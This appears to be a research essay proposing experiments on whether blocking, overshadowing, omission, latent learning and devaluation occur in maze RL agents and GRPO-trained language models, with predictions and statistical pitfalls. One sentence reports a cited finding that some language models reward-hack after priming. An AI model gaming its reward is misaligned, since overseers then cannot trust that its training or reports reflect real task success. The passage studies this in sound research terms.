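*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained maze agents on one goal and then another. Every goal had both a colour and a shape, so the agents, unlike Kamin's rats, never learned about a single cue first. A new experiment could fix this by making the goal a square that displays one or two small marks. The four marks, A, B, C and D, would differ in both colour and shape, and they would swap roles from run to run so that no result depends on one mark being easy to see. Doubling the width of Brown and Young's 16-pixel squares would leave room for two marks side by side.

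Each stage lasts 3 million steps, as in their experiments, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. There are five groups:

- Blocking: mark A, then A and B together.
- Unrelated cue: mark C, then A and B together.
- New network: A and B together, with no earlier training.
- Raised reward: the same as blocking, but the reward doubles in the second stage.
- No B: mark A in both stages.

To test the agents, the experimenter freezes each one and puts it in 200 new mazes with B on one square and D, a mark no agent has encountered, on another. The measure is the share of mazes in which the agent reaches B first minus the share in which it reaches D first. Accidental contacts and a general attraction to marks affect both shares equally, so they cancel. The no-B group shows how far a preference for A spreads to B without any training on B. Recording how much reward the critic predicts next to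 each mark would also be useful.

The experiment would copy each of 64 starting networks into all five groups, making 320 agents, about as many as Brown and Young trained. With 64 agents in each group, an unpaired comparison of two groups has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Matching the agents by starting network should raise that chance.

The table shows how strong a preference for B each account predicts.

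| Training | Shared prediction error | Policy already succeeds | General loss of plasticity | Each cue learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network, A with B | High | High | High | High |
| C, then A with B | High | High | Low | High |
| A, then A with B | Low | Low | Low | High |
| A, then A with B for double reward | High | Low | Low | High |

If loss of plasticity is the cause, the preference for B should be weak after any earlier training, whereas shared prediction error should weaken it only after training on A. If A and B are equally salient and the original reward supports a total strength of 100, shared prediction error should let B reach 50 in a new network or after training on C, but almost nothing after training on A. Doubling the reward after training on A would create a new error of 100, and B would gain 50 of it.

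The second column describes a policy gradient with no prediction error of the Rescorla-Wagner kind. An agent that already reaches the goal 99 times in 100 has little to gain, so it hardly changes. Doubling the reward doubles an update that was already close to zero. The raised-reward group therefore distinguishes two accounts that make the same prediction for ordinary blocking.

The bonus that PPO gives agents for staying unpredictable complicates this. In Brown and Young's model, an object's value stops rising at 1/τ, where τ is the size of the bonus. Repeating their derivation with a reward of R gives R/τ, so doubling the reward would raise that limit from 1.43 to 2.87, and B would gain part of the increase. Unblocking in the actor should then weaken as experimenters reduce the bonus to zero. The critic should show unblocking either way, because it must learn to predict the larger reward.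 Experimenters would also need to turn off advantage rescaling, which would cancel much of the increase. Stable Baselines 3, the library Brown and Young used, rescales advantages in every batch by default.

The animal account fails for these agents if they prefer B as strongly after A as after C. To show this, the C group must clearly prefer B, and the confidence interval should rule out a deficit in the A group of more than, say, a quarter of the C group's score, because a non-significant difference alone does not show that the preferences are equally strong.

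Researchers could also test plasticity directly by copying the agents at the end of the first stage, training them on B alone, and counting the steps they need. If the deficit comes from cue competition, agents trained on A should learn as fast as agents trained on C. Both groups might even learn faster than new networks, because earlier training does not always impair learning. In Schulz's experiment, the copies that had earned their rewards improved more on a new task than their partners did, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected net reward.

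Testing copies of the model saved early in the second stage of training would help separate prediction error from learned inattention as explanations of blocking. Mackintosh's original theory, which is based on learned inattention, predicts no blocking after a single trial with both cues. Azorlosa and Cicala (1986), in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, gave 18 rats one such trial. Rats that had already learned about the noise feared the light less than the others, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts.

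Mackintosh and colleagues had repeatedly failed to find blocking after a single trial with the new cue. Azorlosa and Cicala point out that in most of those experiments the comparison rats had not learned about the new cue after one trial, so blocking could not have been detected. If copies of the agents are saved during training, an experimenter can see when the comparison agents begin to prefer B and compare the groups from that point on.

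### A harmless language-model version

For a language model, the task can be a quiz about invented places. Each question asks which of four names belongs to a harbour town, and the right answer is chosen at random, so the model's prior knowledge doesn't help. Two small symbols follow each name. In the first stage, the right name is always followed by symbol A and a filler symbol, and each wrong name by two fillers. In the second stage, symbols A and B follow the right name. The names appear in random order in both stages. Because every name has two symbols, the model cannot succeed just by choosing a name that has symbols after it.

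The groups are the same as in the mazes: A first, C first, no first stage, A first with a doubled reward in the second stage, and A in both stages. Training uses GRPO with 16 answers to each question. The first stage continues until the model is right 98 per cent of the time, then for as many steps again. The second stage lasts 300 updates. Learning is then turned off, and the model is tested on 400 new questions in which B follows one name and fillers follow the rest. The test measures how often the model chooses B's name, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance, and the log-odds of that choice.

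Each experiment would use 32 seeds on each of at least two model families, because results can differ a great deal between families. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Shared prediction error again predicts that the model will learn little about B after A but learn normally after C, while loss of plasticity predicts poor learning after both. But GRPO should produce weaker blocking than the Rescorla-Wagner rule would. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time still gets at least one wrong answer in 28 per cent of groups of 16, and those groups produce updates. The formula used earlier for option-A training gives a push towards correct answers of 0.14 at 98 per cent accuracy and 0.43 at the chance level of 25 per cent, so the pretrained model begins the second stage with about a third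 of a new model's push. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would begin with about a tenth. Removing that division should therefore strengthen blocking and would be a good extra condition.

Doubling the reward should have no effect under GRPO. Rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts unblocking here, so if B remains blocked, the two learners both show blocking but use different update rules. If the model chooses B as often after A as after C, ordinary blocking has not carried over.

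A language model might also ignore B because it reasons that B is redundant. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a control for such cases called a told copy, which is the untrained model with the training examples, or a description of them, in its prompt. If the told copy also ignores B, the experiment does not show that blocking required changes to the weights. If it follows B, training had an effect that reading did not, provided the copy can use such descriptions on another task. None of the 43 studies audited in the paper had run this control.

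Once the basic design works, arithmetic can replace symbol A. Experimenters would first train the model to solve shuffled problems by writing out its reasoning before answering, then add a symbol that always marks the right option. They could then test the model on questions about invented names, where there is nothing to solve, to see whether its skill at arithmetic had kept it from learning to rely on the symbol.

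### Proposed test of overshadowing

To measure salience in advance, researchers could take five marks like those in the maze experiment and train agents on each mark alone, then train separate agents on each of the ten possible pairs. With 20 starting networks in each of the 15 conditions, this takes 300 agents. All the networks should first learn to navigate using a mark that never appears again. Otherwise, the time an agent takes to learn a cue will mostly be time spent learning about mazes.

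If agents need 100,000 steps to learn one mark and 300,000 to learn another, the first is three times as salient, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that it will end up with 75 per cent of the associative strength when the two are trained together. The experimenters would publish all ten predictions before training the pairs. They would then measure each mark's share as the log-odds of the agent choosing it over a mark it has never seen, divided by the sum of the log-odds for the two marks. Because every starting network goes into every condition, they could also predict each agent's shares separately and test whether individual differences in salience explain the differences between seeds.

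Experimenters would test the agents again after three and ten times as much training. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the weaker mark should have stopped gaining strength by then, whereas gradient starvation allows it to keep gaining slowly. If the marks do not compete, the weaker one should be as strong after training in a pair as after the same amount of training alone, and that result would refute the animal account. If the predicted shares bear no relation to the observed ones across the ten pairs, that would refute only the claim that salience determines which mark becomes stronger.

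In Brown and Young's data, an agent's preference for red depended on the shape paired with it in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. But Brown and Young inferred salience from choices like these, so their salience estimates cannot independently predict them.

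### Proposed test of omission

In the omission procedure, an animal's contact with a signal for food cancels the food. To adapt this to a maze agent, the experimenter first rewards the agent for reaching cheese that always lies on a lit square. In the second phase, the experimenter removes the cheese, and the agent automatically receives a reward after 50 steps unless it has stepped on the lit square. There is no penalty for moving or waiting.

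Train 30 agents on the first phase and copy each into four groups:

- Omission with learning on.
- Omission with learning on, but with walls around the lit square in one episode out of five.
- Omission with the weights frozen.
- A yoked group with learning on, which gets a reward in the same episodes as its partner in the first group, whatever it does.

Without the walls, an agent that always steps on the lit square would never find out that waiting brings reward, and its persistence might only mean that it had stopped exploring. The measure is the share of episodes in which the agent steps on the lit square, minus the share in which it would cross the same square unlit. Experimenters would record this difference for 20,000 episodes, along with the number of episodes each agent takes to halve its initial rate.

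If the square attracts the agent because it signals reward, as a lit key attracts a pigeon, contact should settle at an intermediate level. For example, if the probability of contact p equals the square's strength as a share of its maximum, then p = 1 − p, and the agent should step on the square in half of episodes. A policy gradient should instead reduce contact to the accidental rate, because each contact lowers the reward. Nothing comparable should reduce contact in the yoked group. A steady fall to the accidental rate in the group with walls would refute the animal account for this agent. A policy gradient alone would not easily explain a lasting plateau in that group.

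The frozen agents cannot learn, so they will persist however long the test runs. Their behaviour shows what the agent pursues after the first phase but not how it would respond to correction. Most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization test frozen agents. The pigeons could learn throughout, so only the groups with learning on are comparable to them.

Mishra and colleagues came close to this design when they retrained their models on shuffled answers. But option A was still right about a quarter of the time, so choosing it was sometimes rewarded. A stricter version would retrain the models on questions where the right answer is always at B, C or D, then test them on questions where it can be at any of the four positions.

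### Proposed test of latent learning and devaluation

This design uses a maze with a single junction, a room at each end, and a different token in each room. It compares a plain PPO agent with one that also learns to predict what it will see next and plans with those predictions. Before any reward, each agent goes through 0, 100 or 10,000 episodes of the same recorded random walks, which visit both rooms equally often. The experimenter then places the agent directly in one room, rewards it there ten times, freezes its weights, returns it to the start and records its first turn. Forty agents in each of the six combinations of agent type and number of episodes, each with its own maze and tested 50 times, would be enough to detect a moderate effect.

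A planning agent with a usable map should turn towards the rewarded room more often the more it has explored. A plain agent without one should turn that way about half the time, however much it has explored. If exposure makes no difference to the planning agent even though it can predict both rooms accurately, the latent-learning account fails for that agent. If the plain agent benefits from exposure, its policy must be getting information from something other than reward. Lampinen and colleagues have already run part of this test with agents that passed objects they never had to find, but they did not vary the amount of exposure or introduce the reward separately from the route.

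The devaluation part uses new agents in the same kind of maze. They earn equal reward for reaching either token, with one side closed on each trial, and train for either a short period or ten times as long. They then move to a separate room, where they repeatedly receive one of the tokens without reward. Control agents get the same treatment with a third token that never appears in the maze, which shows whether the extra training alone disrupts behaviour. In the test, both sides are open, there is no reward, and the weights are frozen. This part takes 320 agents, 40 in each of the eight combinations.

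An agent should avoid the side with the worthless token if it is goal-directed, but not if it acts from habit. Rats typically become less sensitive to devaluation with longer training, so a network that is equally sensitive after short and long training would not match them. It might still match people, since Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining.

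Schulz and Scheuber outline a similar experiment for a language-model agent but have not run it. They add a test of whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome, because an agent may keep choosing a worthless outcome out of habit or because it never learned where that outcome was. They would also disable the pathway from cue to response, if the network has one that an experimenter can isolate. This should restore sensitivity to devaluation if habit was overriding the agent's knowledge, but not if the agent never had it.

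### Pitfalls in running these designs

The choice of test can determine which goal an agent appears to have. An agent that ignores B when D is closer may still prefer B at equal distances, so the mazes need to balance distance and the number of turns. Placing two goals apart in a maze also doesn't guarantee that the maze distinguishes between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "possibly" distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for the reward correlate does badly on the intended goal. They include "possibly" because another policy that pursues the correlate equally well may also satisfy the intended goal, for example when the cheese is on the way to the corner.

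An agent may also fail because it lacks skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this by testing capabilities first, then changing the layout of a grid while keeping the task equally difficult. It also examines whether the network's internal activity contains information about the goal. In the blocking design, every agent should be able to reach mark A in mirror images of the test mazes, because an agent that cannot do so provides no evidence about B.

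Experiments with too few seeds can appear to support almost any account. In one set of 16 random-reward runs from the same OLMo checkpoint, Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 4.5 points, but the best run gained 66.5. If single runs had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average would be about 17 points for three runs and about 4 for 64. Brown and Young's experiments used one seed for each sequence of goals, so they cannot show whether a particular pair of goals produces blocking.

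Performance at the ceiling can hide differences in learning. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, trained mice to expect sugar after a light and then added a noise. The light blocked learning about the noise after 200 trials but not after 80, although the two groups responded about equally to the light by the time the noise was added. When the noise came first and the light was added, 80 trials were enough for blocking. An agent that reaches mark A in every maze may also still be learning about A, so the experiment should include at least two lengths of first-stage training. Log-odds and the critic's predictions are better measures of whether the first stage is complete, because they can keep changing after the success rate has stopped rising.

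The network must also represent the two cues separately. If half of its response to A carries over to B because it represents the marks similarly, an agent trained only on A will also approach B, and an experimenter could mistake this for a failure of blocking. Subtracting the no-B group's score helps, but it is better to test the marks directly before the main experiment by training some spare copies to approach A and avoid B, and others to do the reverse. If the copies learn slowly, the experiment needs different marks. Qiao found that blocking in small trained DeltaNet models survived until the cosine similarity of the two cues' internal representations reached about 0.55, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That figure is for memory within a prompt, so experimenters would need to find separate limits for maze agents and GRPO.
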